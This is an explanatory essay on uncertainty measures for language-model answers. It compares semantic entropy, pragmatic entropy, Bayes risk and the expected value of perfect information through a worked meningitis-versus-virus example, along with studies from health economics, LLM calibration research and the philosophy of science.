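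Janina Hosiasson proved in 1931 that evidence that takes no trouble to get cannot make a decision worse in expectation, and I. J. Good made the result widely known in 1967. But if the 90% test took 5 units of trouble, the parent should skip it, because it saves only 4.05. The result can also fail in some strategic situations, where other people change their behaviour because they know what the decision-maker has learned.

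A more important condition for users of AI is that the expected loss is calculated with the decision-maker's own probabilities, so free information can do harm on average if they overrate its source. If the parent believes the test is 90% accurate when it is really 70% accurate, and acts on the results, their true expected loss is 21.35, compared with 14.5 without the test.

### When entropy and EVPI move in opposite directions

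Let $p$ be the probability of meningitis. Staying at home has an expected loss of $1000p$, and seeing a doctor has one of $10+90p$. The two are equal when $910p=10$, so the best action switches at $p=1/91$, or about 1.1%. With perfect information the expected loss is $100p$. Subtracting this from the lower of the other two gives

$$\text{EVPI}=\begin{cases}900p & \text{if } p\le 1/91\\ 10(1-p) & \text{if } p\ge 1/91\end{cases}$$

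| Probability of meningitis | Home | Doctor | With perfect information | EVPI | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.1% (1 in 91) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 50 | 14.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 200 | 28 | 20 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 500 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 900 | 91 | 90 | 1 | 0.47 |

Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare present the same idea as a graph. The expected loss of each action is a straight line when plotted against $p$, and so is the expected loss with perfect information. Without further information, a decision-maker chooses the action with the lower line, and EVPI is the vertical gap between that line and the perfect-information line. The gap widens until the lines for home and doctor cross, then narrows. The notes plot utilities instead of losses, so higher is better and their graph is upside down relative to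 this description.

As the probability of meningitis rises from 1.1% to 50%, entropy increases more than elevenfold, while the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) falls by half. Entropy is highest when the two states are equally likely, whereas EVPI is highest when the two actions have the same expected loss. With two states and two actions, this happens at the same probability only if both mistakes add the same loss. Staying at home adds 900 to the loss if the illness is meningitis, and an unnecessary visit adds only 10, so the parent should see a doctor once the probability of meningitis exceeds about 1.1%.

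If a hospital could check only one of two children, one with a 1.1% chance of meningitis and one with a 50% chance, information about the first would be worth about twice as much, because that child's parent is on the borderline of going to a doctor. The second child's parent should go unless the check makes it nearly certain that the illness is mild. Choosing by entropy would favour checking the second child.

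The calculation also eases one of the difficulties with losses, because nobody has to put an absolute number on how bad a child's death is. The switching point depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other, here 900 to 10, or 90 to 1. Anyone who acts already makes a rough judgement of this kind. A parent who goes to the doctor when the chance of meningitis is 5% is treating a missed case as at least 19 times as bad as a wasted visit, and one who stays at home when the chance is 0.1% is treating it as at most 999 times as bad. The range between those figures is wide, and people will disagree within it.

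The decision-based measure has a harder problem because it peaks at such a low probability. If a model names meningitis in 1 of every 91 answers, about 80% of samples of 20 answers will not include it. Counting the answers would then give a probability of zero and an EVPI of zero, even though the true EVPI is at its highest. Entropy would also be zero, but rare answers add little to entropy anyway. They can greatly affect a measure over decisions, so that measure needs either many more samples or another way to find the serious possibilities the model might name.

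### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers made a version of this argument decades before language models existed. They often use a decision model to compare treatments, which is a calculation that combines estimates such as the death rate from surgery and the quality of life afterwards. Because these estimates are uncertain, the researchers then run a sensitivity analysis to find which ones could change the choice of treatment.

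One way to measure how sensitive a decision is to an uncertain estimate was to see how close the estimate lay to the threshold at which another treatment would become best. Another was to calculate the probability that the best treatment would change, and a third used entropy. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) objected that these measures reflect only how likely the decision is to change, while the gain from changing it is often small. They proposed the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) instead and compared it with the probability-based and entropy-based measures on three problems from the medical literature. They concluded that the older measures can dramatically overstate how sensitive a decision is.

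In a follow-up, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) showed that EVPI is the probability that perfect information would change the best action, multiplied by the average loss avoided when it does. The rash example shows why both matter. If the chance of meningitis is 1%, the parent should stay at home, and perfect information has a 1% chance of changing that decision. If it is 5%, the parent should see a doctor, and the chance of a change is 95%. Measured by the probability of change alone, the second parent's decision is 95 times as sensitive. But the EVPI is nearly the same, 9 for the first parent and 9.5 for the second, because a change would avoid a loss of 900 for the first parent and only 10 for the second.

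The 1999 paper applies EVPI to a published analysis of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, part of the throat. The options included surgery, radiation and combinations of the two, and the original analysis found that surgery followed by radiation was best, with an expected 108 additional quality-adjusted weeks of life. Its threshold graphs suggested that the decision was quite sensitive to how much adding radiation to surgery improved disease-free survival, and somewhat sensitive to four other estimates: the death rate from surgery, disease-free survival after surgery, and quality of life after each treatment.

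Felli and Hazen gave each uncertain estimate a probability distribution and used simulation to work out what it would be worth to know the true values:

| What the decision-maker learns | EVPI, as a share of the 108 weeks |
|---|---|
| All the uncertain estimates | 5.62% (about 6 weeks) |
| Disease-free survival and quality of life after radiation | 3.29% (about 3.6 weeks) |
| Disease-free survival after radiation, and the death rate from surgery | 2.95% (about 3.2 weeks) |
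| Any one of the five "sensitive" estimates | Less than 1.2% (at most 1.3 weeks) |

The most valuable estimate was disease-free survival after radiation, which was not on the original list of sensitive estimates. Funders guided by the graphs would have spent money on studying a less valuable one.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Felli and Hazen had to construct the distributions from ranges and informal remarks in the original article, and they assumed the estimates were independent. They also counted a "false sensitivity" whenever the older method flagged an estimate with a low EVPI, which takes for granted that EVPI is the right standard. The results show that the measures can disagree about a real medical decision, but the reason to prefer EVPI is the argument that a change of treatment matters only as far as it helps the patient. Felli and Hazen leave the decision-maker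 to say how many weeks of life are enough to matter, so using EVPI still requires some of the judgement it was supposed to make explicit.

### Whether uncertainty should stop a decision

Claxton (1999), a health economist, took the argument further in *The irrelevance of inference*. Health services commonly looked for statistical significance before accepting that a new treatment was better than the old one. Claxton argued that significance has no bearing on which treatment to adopt.

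The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) explains the reasoning to statisticians. It uses the incremental net benefit, which is the extra health from the new treatment, converted to money at the rate the health service is willing to pay, minus the extra cost:

$$\text{INB}=K\Delta_e-\Delta_c$$

where $\Delta_e$ is the average gain in health, $\Delta_c$ is the average extra cost, and $K$ is the amount the service will pay for one unit of health.

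Suppose a new drug adds 0.1 years of healthy life on average and costs £1,000 more, and the service will pay £20,000 for a healthy year. The net benefit is £2,000 − £1,000 = £1,000 per patient. If the standard error is £800, the result is 1.25 standard errors above zero, which falls short of the usual standard for significance. Yet with a normal distribution, the new drug has an 89% chance of being the better choice. If the service rejects the drug for lack of significance, it gives up an expected £1,000 per patient.

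Claxton's argument depends on the service having to choose one treatment or the other. Putting off the decision leaves patients on the old drug, so it has the same effect as choosing that drug. The loss from a mistake is also the same whichever drug came first, but a significance test favours the old drug only because it was already in use.

Uncertainty still matters to the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. In the example, the EVPI is about £40 per patient. If 100,000 people will need treatment, settling the question would be worth up to £4 million, so no study that costs more can be worthwhile.

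A fixed limit on entropy has the same fault as a significance test, since it requires the same certainty for every decision. Suppose a company blocks any chatbot answer with a semantic entropy above 0.5 bits. It would block the answers in case A, even though they all lead to the right action, and let through "mild virus" in case B, even though the parent should see a doctor.

The post accepts Claxton's argument but ends by noting that decision-makers can always keep the money and wait for more evidence. This weakens the argument's main premise, because the choice is not always between two treatments today. When waiting is possible, uncertainty can affect whether a treatment is adopted.

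Decision theory can accommodate this by adding "wait" to the list of actions. Suppose the health service could settle the question by delaying the new drug for a year. Each patient treated during that year would lose £1,000 on average, and each later patient would gain about £40, so delay would be worthwhile only if there were at least about 25 later patients for every one who went without. If the research can continue after adoption, there is no need to wait. Delay makes more sense if the service could not withdraw the drug later, or if doctors would refuse to enrol patients in a trial once everyone could have it. The reply therefore limits Claxton's conclusion but does not justify the significance test, because the case for waiting depends on the number of patients and the size of the losses, which a significance level does not include.

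Even so, health economists kept studying uncertainty. Griffin (2010), in the York doctoral thesis *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, discusses why evaluations should include it and how the results can inform decisions. The University of York's case study of the research's influence, *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, cites two externally funded pilot studies and funding from NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to provide. The university had an interest in presenting the work as influential, and use of the method in health economics has grown slowly. One reason is that values of information are hard to interpret. EVPI has no fixed maximum, unlike the entropy of four options, which can never exceed 2 bits, so it is hard to tell whether a given figure is large.

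### Stakes and uncertainty

Critics can object that EVPI measures how much is at stake rather than how uncertain anyone is, since a measure of uncertainty should change only when someone's knowledge does. If every loss in the table were ten times as large, the EVPI in case B would rise from 9.5 to 95, although the parent would know just as much about the rash.

Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, held that statistics is the study of uncertainty and that inference is valuable only if people can use it. He therefore extended his account to decisions, but kept them separate from inference. Inference, he held, rests on probability alone, and utilities come in only at the next stage, when someone has to act.

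The objection is right that EVPI does not describe a state of knowledge by itself, but EVPI does not simply follow the stakes. If the parent knew for certain that the child had meningitis, the stakes would be at their highest, but the EVPI would be zero because there would be nothing left to learn. A worse outcome does not always raise the EVPI either. If the loss from untreated meningitis were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the EVPI in case B would still be 9.5, because the parent would see a doctor with either loss and would want the information only to avoid an unnecessary visit.

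The blog Healthcare Economist lists three influences on the value of information about a new drug: how far apart the options already seem, how uncertain the estimates are, and how serious a mistake would be. Uncertainty alone is enough for someone who only wants to know how likely the model is to be wrong, but someone deciding which answers to check also needs the other two, or they will check answers when the result wouldn't change their decision.

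Measures of spread can also imply a loss function, even when none is stated. Suppose the task is to guess an unknown number and the loss is the squared error. The best guess is the average, its expected loss is the variance, and perfect information would reduce the loss to zero. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore the variance, and the MUCM toolkit accordingly treats variance as a special case of the decision-based measure.

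The same is true of entropy, as Hazen noted in *Value of information without utilities?*, a contribution to an online discussion. Suppose the parent had to announce a probability for each illness, with a loss equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true one. In case B, the best announcement is 95% for a virus and 5% for meningitis. Its expected loss equals the entropy, 0.29, because both are calculated with the same sum. A parent who knew the illness would give it 100% and have no loss, so the EVPI is also 0.29. Anyone who ranks answers for checking by their entropy is therefore also using a set of losses, in which overlooking meningitis is no worse than overlooking an equally improbable harmless virus.

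## Measures that lie between the two

Semantic entropy needs only the probabilities of the meaning classes, while the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) also needs a loss for every action in every state. Several measures need less than the full table of losses, or replace the user's losses with standard ones.

### Grouping answers by best action

One option is to keep entropy but merge the meaning classes that call for the same action. This gives the pragmatic entropy of Niu and Zhang. For each meaning class $c$, find the action $a^*(c)$ that would be best if that class were true. Then add up the probabilities of all the classes that share a best action, and take the entropy of the totals:

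$$P(a)=\sum_{c:\,a^*(c)=a}P(c)\qquad\qquad H_p=-\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

As with grouping by management plan, the uncertainty in case A of the child's rash falls from 2 bits to 0, and in case B it stays at 0.29 bits because the two illnesses require different actions.

Merging classes can never raise the entropy. When two classes with probabilities $p$ and $q$ merge, the entropy falls by

$$(p+q)\,h\!\left(\frac{p}{p+q}\right)$$

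where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$. This is the uncertainty about which of the two classes is true, multiplied by the chance that one of them is, and it can't be negative. In the example of the French capital, merging "Paris" (0.5) with "It's Paris" (0.4) removes 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 bits, which is the fall from 1.36 to 0.47. Going from wordings to meanings is one round of merging and going from meanings to actions is another, so pragmatic entropy is at most equal to semantic entropy, which is at most equal to the entropy of the wordings.

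Niu and Zhang illustrate this with a self-driving car that may meet a green light (23%), a yellow light (22%), a short red (25%) or a long red (30%). The entropy of the four signals is 1.99 bits. Green and yellow both mean "proceed with caution", so merging them lowers the entropy to 1.54 bits. The two reds differ in meaning, but the car should stop at both, so merging them as well gives a pragmatic entropy of 0.99 bits.

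This ordering holds only if everything in a meaning class has the same best action. Niu and Zhang require any class that fails this condition to be split, but another of their examples breaks the rule. In that example, the light is green 60% of the time, yellow 30% and red 10%, and green and yellow again form one class. Going is best for that class on average, so the pragmatic entropy is 0.47 bits. But under their table of utilities, the car should stop at a yellow light. Splitting the class raises the chance that stopping is best from 10% to 40%, and the pragmatic entropy to 0.97 bits, about twice the semantic entropy of the original classes.

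Suppose half of a language model's answers recommend an antibiotic and half recommend penicillin. The looser test that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies would put them all in one class, because penicillin is an antibiotic and the answers don't contradict each other. The semantic entropy would be zero, even though the difference matters a great deal to a child allergic to penicillin.

Pragmatic entropy depends on which action is best in each state, but not on how much better it is. Suppose the parent's loss from untreated meningitis were 101 instead of 1,000. Seeing a doctor, with a loss of 100, would still be the best action for meningitis, so the pragmatic entropy of case B would still be 0.29 bits. The EVPI would fall from 9.5 to 0.05, because a parent who wrongly stayed at home would lose only 1 more than by seeing a doctor. Like semantic entropy, pragmatic entropy would favour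 checking the child with a 50% chance of meningitis over the one with a 1.1% chance.

Leaving out the stakes makes sense for the communication problem that Niu and Zhang set out to solve. They prove that pragmatic entropy is the smallest average number of bits needed to tell someone which action is best. The length of that message does not depend on how bad meningitis is. They define a separate value of information to measure the benefit of receiving the message. Pragmatic entropy has the advantage over EVPI of a fixed maximum. With two possible actions, it cannot exceed 1 bit, however many illnesses appear in the model's answers.

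### Semantic entropy over choices

Some researchers already group answers by the choice they lead to and call the result semantic entropy. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) pool the answers of several models. For multiple-choice questions, they count two answers as equivalent if they select the same option, whatever the reasoning. For mathematics, they compare only the final results.

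*Calibrated?* takes the same approach to medical licensing questions with four options. Each model answers every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. The measure is the entropy of the chosen options divided by its maximum, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

When a question asks which drug to prescribe, the options are actions, so the result of this calculation is very close to pragmatic entropy. When it asks for a diagnosis, the options are states, and two of them may call for the same treatment. Good results for "semantic entropy" on treatment questions therefore also support grouping answers by action, and are little evidence that measuring uncertainty over meanings is better.

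### The expected loss of the best action

Another approach starts from the loss and lets it determine the measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, take up an idea that the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Philip Dawid developed in 1962 and 1998. They measure uncertainty by the Bayes risk, which is the first term in the formula for EVPI:

$$h(p)=\min_a\sum_z p(z)\,\ell(a,z)$$

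Choosing a loss therefore also determines the measure of uncertainty, so two people with different losses may need different measures. Three standard losses each give a familiar result.

Squared error gives the variance, because the expected loss of a guess $a$ at an unknown number $z$ with mean $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-z)^2\right]=(a-m)^2+\operatorname{Var}(z)$$

and the first term is zero when the guess is the mean. Suppose a model answers "three days" and "four days" equally often when asked how long cooked rice keeps. The best guess is 3.5 days and the variance is 0.25. If it answered "one day" and "six days" equally often, the best guess would be the same but the variance would be 6.25. The entropy is 1 bit both times, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are.

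Logarithmic loss gives the entropy, as in the example of the parent who has to announce a probability for each illness. If $q$ is the set of announced probabilities, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 q(z)=H(p)+\sum_z p(z)\log_2\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. In case B, a parent who announced 50% for each illness would have an expected loss of 1 bit, 0.71 bits more than with the honest announcement.

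With exact-match loss, also called 0–1 loss, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. The expected loss of an answer is the probability that it is wrong, so the best action is to give the most probable answer:

$$h(p)=1-\max_z p(z)$$

This comes to 0.75 in case A and 0.05 in case B. Naming the illness is much harder in case A, so a measure that starts from a loss can still rank case A higher. To rank case B higher, the loss has to reflect what happens to the child:

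| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 2 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Bayes risk with exact-match loss | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Pragmatic entropy | 0 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Bayes risk with the parent's losses | 0 | 14.5 |
| EVPI with the parent's losses | 0 | 9.5 |

Exact-match loss suits someone who only wants to know whether the most common answer is right, but entropy may rank questions differently. If a question has two equally common answers, the Bayes risk is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. If a second question has one answer with 60% and four others with 10% each, the Bayes risk is lower, at 0.4, but the entropy is higher, at 1.77 bits. Ranking by entropy would put the second question first for checking, although its most common answer is more likely to be right.

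### Losses for free-form answers

The parent's loss table has only four entries, but a free-form answer has too many possible forms to list. Wang and Holmes therefore replace the table with a score for how similar an answer is to a correct one. A second language model can assign the score, given instructions about what matters for the task. Since the correct answer is unknown, the method treats each sampled answer as correct in turn. The best answer is the one with the highest average similarity to the sampled answers, and the Bayes risk is its average dissimilarity to them.

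Semantic equivalence is a special case, in which two answers score 1 if they have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. The answers about sotorasib fell into classes of 60%, 30% and 10%, so their Bayes risk is 0.4. A score that compares only the answers to the question would also give zero uncertainty to the ten answers that all say the Earth is round but give different reasons.

The figure of 0.4 applies if the user gets the most common answer. A chatbot normally gives a single random answer instead, and the chance that two random answers differ in meaning is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. Wang and Holmes argue that the measure should match how the system picks its answer, and in their question-answering experiments they used the version for a single random answer.

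In those experiments they drew 1,000 questions from each of five sets and tested models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 families, with GPT-4o mini rating the similarity of answers. They examined calibration, which means that questions with a Bayes risk of 0.3, for example, should also have an average loss of 0.3 when measured against the reference answers. Bayes risk was generally better calibrated than P(True) or the confidence that models stated when asked, except on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common human misconceptions. The comparison somewhat favoured Bayes risk, since only Bayes risk used the similarity score by which the researchers judged the answers.

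Wang and Holmes also revisited a finding by Tian and colleagues (2023) that training a model to follow instructions makes its token probabilities less well calibrated, adding 0.1 to 0.2 to the calibration error on three question sets. Using Llama 3.1 70B and a loss based on similarity, they found that calibration worsened much less, except on TruthfulQA. Some of the earlier increase in error may therefore have come from the wording of answers rather than their content, although the two studies tested different models.

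In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) first convert each answer into a simpler form that suits the task. A trivia answer becomes a label, an answer with several parts becomes a set, and a summary becomes a graph of relations such as "Paris is the capital of France". They then choose a distance between these forms and calculate the Bayes risk with that distance as the loss.

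For sets, the distance is the number of items that appear in one set but not the other. The best answer includes every item that appears in at least half of the sampled answers, and the Bayes risk is

$$\sum_k \min\{P(k),\,1-P(k)\}$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of answers that include item $k$. Suppose a model is asked which oceans border a country. If half of its answers are "Pacific" and half are "Pacific and Atlantic", they disagree about one ocean and the risk is 0.5. If half are "Pacific and Atlantic" and half are "Indian and Arctic", they disagree about four and the risk is 2. Semantic entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

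The best answer may be one the model never gave. In an example from the paper, each sampled answer names a different ocean. No ocean appears in half of the answers, so the best answer is an empty set and the system gives no answer. This happens because the loss treats a wrong item and a missing item as equally bad. A user who would prefer a doubtful suggestion to none needs a different loss.

Tomov and colleagues tested the method on four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, with 20 samples per question. They measured how well each kind of uncertainty ranked the answers by quality, using a ratio that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows averages over the four models. "Entropy after conversion" is the entropy of the converted answers and does not use the distance.

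| Task (form of the converted answers) | Measure of quality | Semantic entropy | Entropy after conversion | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with one answer (labels) | Exact match | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Questions with several answers (sets) | Overlap with the correct set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Finnish–English translation (numerical representations) | COMET, a learned quality score | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
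| News summaries (graphs) | AlignScore, a score for factual consistency | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Questions with several answers (probabilities) | Divergence from the true probabilities | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

For trivia, the kind of task Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy for, Bayes risk is no better than the entropy of the labels, and with two of the four models another method did better than both. The gains are larger where answers can be partly right, and they come mainly from the distance, since conversion alone adds little. For translations and summaries, the researchers calculated the risk with one score and judged quality with another, so the advantage there isn't simply a result of using the same score for both.

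The method can also improve the answers. On questions with several answers, Gemma 3 4B made an average of 0.89 mistakes per answer with beam search, a standard way of finding a highly probable text. Choosing the answer with the lowest Bayes risk reduced this to 0.73.

Tomov and colleagues also show that, if a question has only one correct answer, the Bayes risk is never higher than the average distance between the sampled answers and the truth. For example, if the most common answer makes up 40% of the sample, the Bayes risk under exact-match loss is 60%. At least 60% of the answers must then be wrong, because at most one distinct answer can be right. A high Bayes risk therefore guarantees that many answers are wrong. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a Bayes risk of zero, so a low Bayes risk doesn't show that the answers are right.

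These losses measure how far an answer is from a correct one, not how much harm it does. A translation of a medicine label that leaves out the word "not" may still be very close to the correct one by most measures of distance. Measuring distance improves on semantic entropy when the harm grows with the size of the error, as it roughly does for a list with missing items. It doesn't help the parent in case B, who needs to know what happens to a child with untreated meningitis.

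### Loss that information cannot prevent

With the parent's own losses, the Bayes risk in case B is 14.5 and the EVPI is 9.5. The difference of 5 is the expected loss that would remain if the parent knew the illness, because the child has a 5% chance of meningitis, which has a loss of 100 even with prompt treatment.

Bayes risk can therefore be high when there is nothing left to learn. For a child who certainly has meningitis, Bayes risk is 100 and the EVPI is 0. A hospital that used Bayes risk to decide which cases to check would check this child before the one in case B, even though checking this child's diagnosis would change nothing.

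The test for meningitis that gives the right result 90% of the time shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions:

| Result of the test | Chance of this result | Chance of meningitis | Bayes risk | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 5% | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| Positive | 14% | 32% | 38.9 | 6.8 |
| Negative | 86% | 0.6% | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Average after the test | | 5% | 10.45 | 5.45 |

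A positive result is bad news, so the Bayes risk rises. The EVPI falls because the parent is now more likely to be right to see a doctor and has less to gain from further information. Averaged over the possible test results, both measures fall by 4.05, which is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for this test. They fall by the same amount because they differ only by the loss that remains under perfect information, which averages 5 both before and after the test. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* uses this link to define the expected reduction in uncertainty from new data, and states that this reduction equals the EVSI when the decision-maker updates exactly by Bayes' rule.

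We can also remove the unavoidable loss from the start by subtracting the lowest loss in each state from all the losses in that state. Care at home then has a loss of 0 for a mild illness and 900 for meningitis, and seeing a doctor has losses of 10 and 0. With this table, the Bayes risk in case B is 9.5, the same as the EVPI. Squared error and exact-match loss don't need this correction, because someone who knows the truth can always reach a loss of zero. The same is true of logarithmic loss when the state is one of a list of options.

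Even then, the information that would remove the uncertainty may not be available. For this reason, Wang and Holmes propose a measure of reducible uncertainty, meaning the part of the Bayes risk that a particular kind of information could be expected to remove:

$$\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid D}\left[r(a,y)\right]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\mid D}\left[r(a,y)\right]$$

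Here $a$ is the answer given, $y$ is a possible correct answer, $r$ is the loss, and $D$ is the extra information. The first term is the expected loss of the best answer chosen without $D$, and the second is the expected loss when the choice can depend on $D$. The expression has the same form as EVSI, except that the model generates the possible values of $D$.

The researchers tested the measure on translation from English into Kurdish and Tamil, with 500 sentences for each language. The model saw either 4 or 128 example translations before translating a sentence. Using 128 gave better results but required a much longer prompt, so the task was to choose which sentences should get it. To estimate a sentence's reducible uncertainty, they had the model write four similar sentences, translate them, and then translate the original again with these as extra examples. They repeated this five times,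 with eight translations each time.

With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, choosing sentences by reducible uncertainty improved the translations more than choosing at random, but choosing by Bayes risk did not always do so. The researchers scored translations by their overlap with a reference text, so a sentence that can be translated well in many ways has a high Bayes risk that extra examples can't reduce.

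The advantage was smaller with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had an average calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.08 for GPT-4o. A poorly calibrated model is probably also worse at predicting what it would learn from new examples, and the estimate of reducible uncertainty relies on that prediction.

### The decision problem behind entropy

Entropy is the Bayes risk for logarithmic loss, so it corresponds to a decision problem. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the EVPI of some decision problem. They show that a measure is valid if and only if it is zero when the state is known and concave in the probabilities.

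*Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues, 2022) explains concavity with a coin flip. Suppose the coin decides which of two sets of probabilities applies. A person who sees how it lands should be less uncertain, on average, than one who does not. With a concave measure, the average uncertainty after seeing the coin is never higher than the uncertainty before.

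Some plausible measures fail this condition. One subtracts the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers from 1, so a small gap means high uncertainty. Suppose roseola has a probability of 50%, and fifth disease and chickenpox have 25% each. The gap is 25 percentage points, so the uncertainty is 0.75. A doctor who knows which illness the child has then rules out either fifth disease or chickenpox, choosing at random if the child has roseola. Whichever one the doctor rules out, roseola and the remaining illness become equally likely, and the uncertainty rises to 1. Free information can't make a decision worse on average, so no decision problem corresponds to this measure.

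Variance, entropy, pragmatic entropy and exact-match risk are all valid, but Bayes risk with the parent's original losses is not, because it isn't zero when the state is known. The test is lenient, and Frankel and Kamenica present it as little more than a restatement of a known result. For any measure that passes the test, they can construct a decision problem in which someone announces probabilities and loses more the further these are from the truth. To show that entropy suits a particular user, one would have to show that the user's problem resembles the problem constructed for entropy.

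In the decision problem behind entropy, a person who announces a probability of zero for something that then happens has an infinite loss. Frankel and Kamenica point out that no decision problem with finite losses has entropy as its EVPI. With the parent's table, the EVPI is 900 times the probability of meningitis when that probability is small. Entropy divided by the probability keeps growing as the probability falls, from about 11 at one in a thousand to about 21 at one in a million, and no finite loss for untreated meningitis would reproduce this growth.

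Entropy also corresponds to a choice of code. Someone who reports illnesses by code and wants short messages on average should give short codes to common illnesses and long codes to rare ones. The average length then depends on the entropy. This would suit an engineer compressing medical records, but it has little to do with whether to take a child to hospital.

For two states, Frankel and Kamenica give a third interpretation that is closer to the parent's problem. Consider a person who acts only if the probability $p$ of some state is at least $r$. With the losses scaled so that the two possible mistakes add up to 1, the EVPI is

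$$C_r(p)=\begin{cases}p(1-r) & \text{if } p\le r\\ r(1-p) & \text{if } p>r\end{cases}$$

The parent should see a doctor if the chance of meningitis is above 1 in 91, so $r=1/91$. Since the parent's two mistakes add 900 and 10 to the loss, the EVPI is 910 times $C_r(p)$, which gives 9.5 in case B. Entropy, in natural logarithms, is a weighted sum over every possible threshold:

$$H(p)=\int_0^1\frac{C_r(p)}{r(1-r)}\,dr$$

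The weights are largest for thresholds close to 0 and 1. Every tenfold range of odds has the same total weight, so thresholds with odds from 1:1,000 to 1:100 together have as much weight as those from 1:100 to 1:10. The total weight over all thresholds is infinite, so entropy is not an average over any actual population of users. Giving every threshold the same weight instead produces a measure proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome.

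This kind of weighting may be reasonable for someone who doesn't know which mistake is worse, or by how much, but the parent has some idea. The weights are symmetrical around 50%, so entropy gives as much weight to people who would rather miss a case of meningitis than see a doctor unnecessarily as to people with the opposite preference.

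## What to measure when the user's decision is unknown

Every decision-based figure for the child's rash came from a table with two actions and four losses. An assistant that receives only the question "What could this rash be?" has no such table. Philosophers of science argued over the same difficulty in the 1950s. In their version, the expert was a scientist and the users were everyone who might rely on a result.

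### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses that evidence never completely verifies, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that ethical judgements are part of scientific method, and that scientists who make them without noticing leave that part of the method out of control.

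Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be probable enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a physician who wants to inoculate children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for those with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution was to give the physician and the vet the same probability and let each apply their own losses.

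Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 95%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 95%, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the proposal. He also conceded that the proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

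Sampled answers make Rudner's objection concrete. If one of 20 answers names meningitis, the estimate is 5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The parent's best action changes at 1.1%, which is inside that range. The parent can still choose between home and a doctor, because the expected loss of each action depends only on the average of the possible probabilities. The width of the interval matters for deciding whether to draw more answers, which also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's objection therefore holds for how much evidence to gather, even if Jeffrey is right about what to report afterwards.

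### Reporting and acting

Jeffrey's proposal suits a chatbot that lists the possible illnesses with their probabilities. Simeone's lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) prove that if those probabilities are correct, someone who minimises expected loss needs nothing else from the evidence.

Some people would rather limit how badly things can go. Simeone models them as wanting the best result they can count on with some chosen probability, and shows that they then need only a set of possible states that contains the truth with at least that probability. They pick the action whose worst case within the set is least bad. In case B, a parent who wants 90% assurance can use a set that contains only the mild virus, and stays at home. A parent who wants 99% assurance has to include meningitis. The worst case is then a loss of 1,000 at home and 100 with a doctor,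 so this parent sees a doctor. Both parents can work out their sets from the same list of probabilities.

Even a list requires a choice about where to stop. An assistant that omits every illness below 5% has in effect decided that nobody would act on a smaller chance, but this parent should act at 1.1%. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's original argument but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Steele's case concerns both the form in which scientists have to communicate their results and the difference between private and public decisions.

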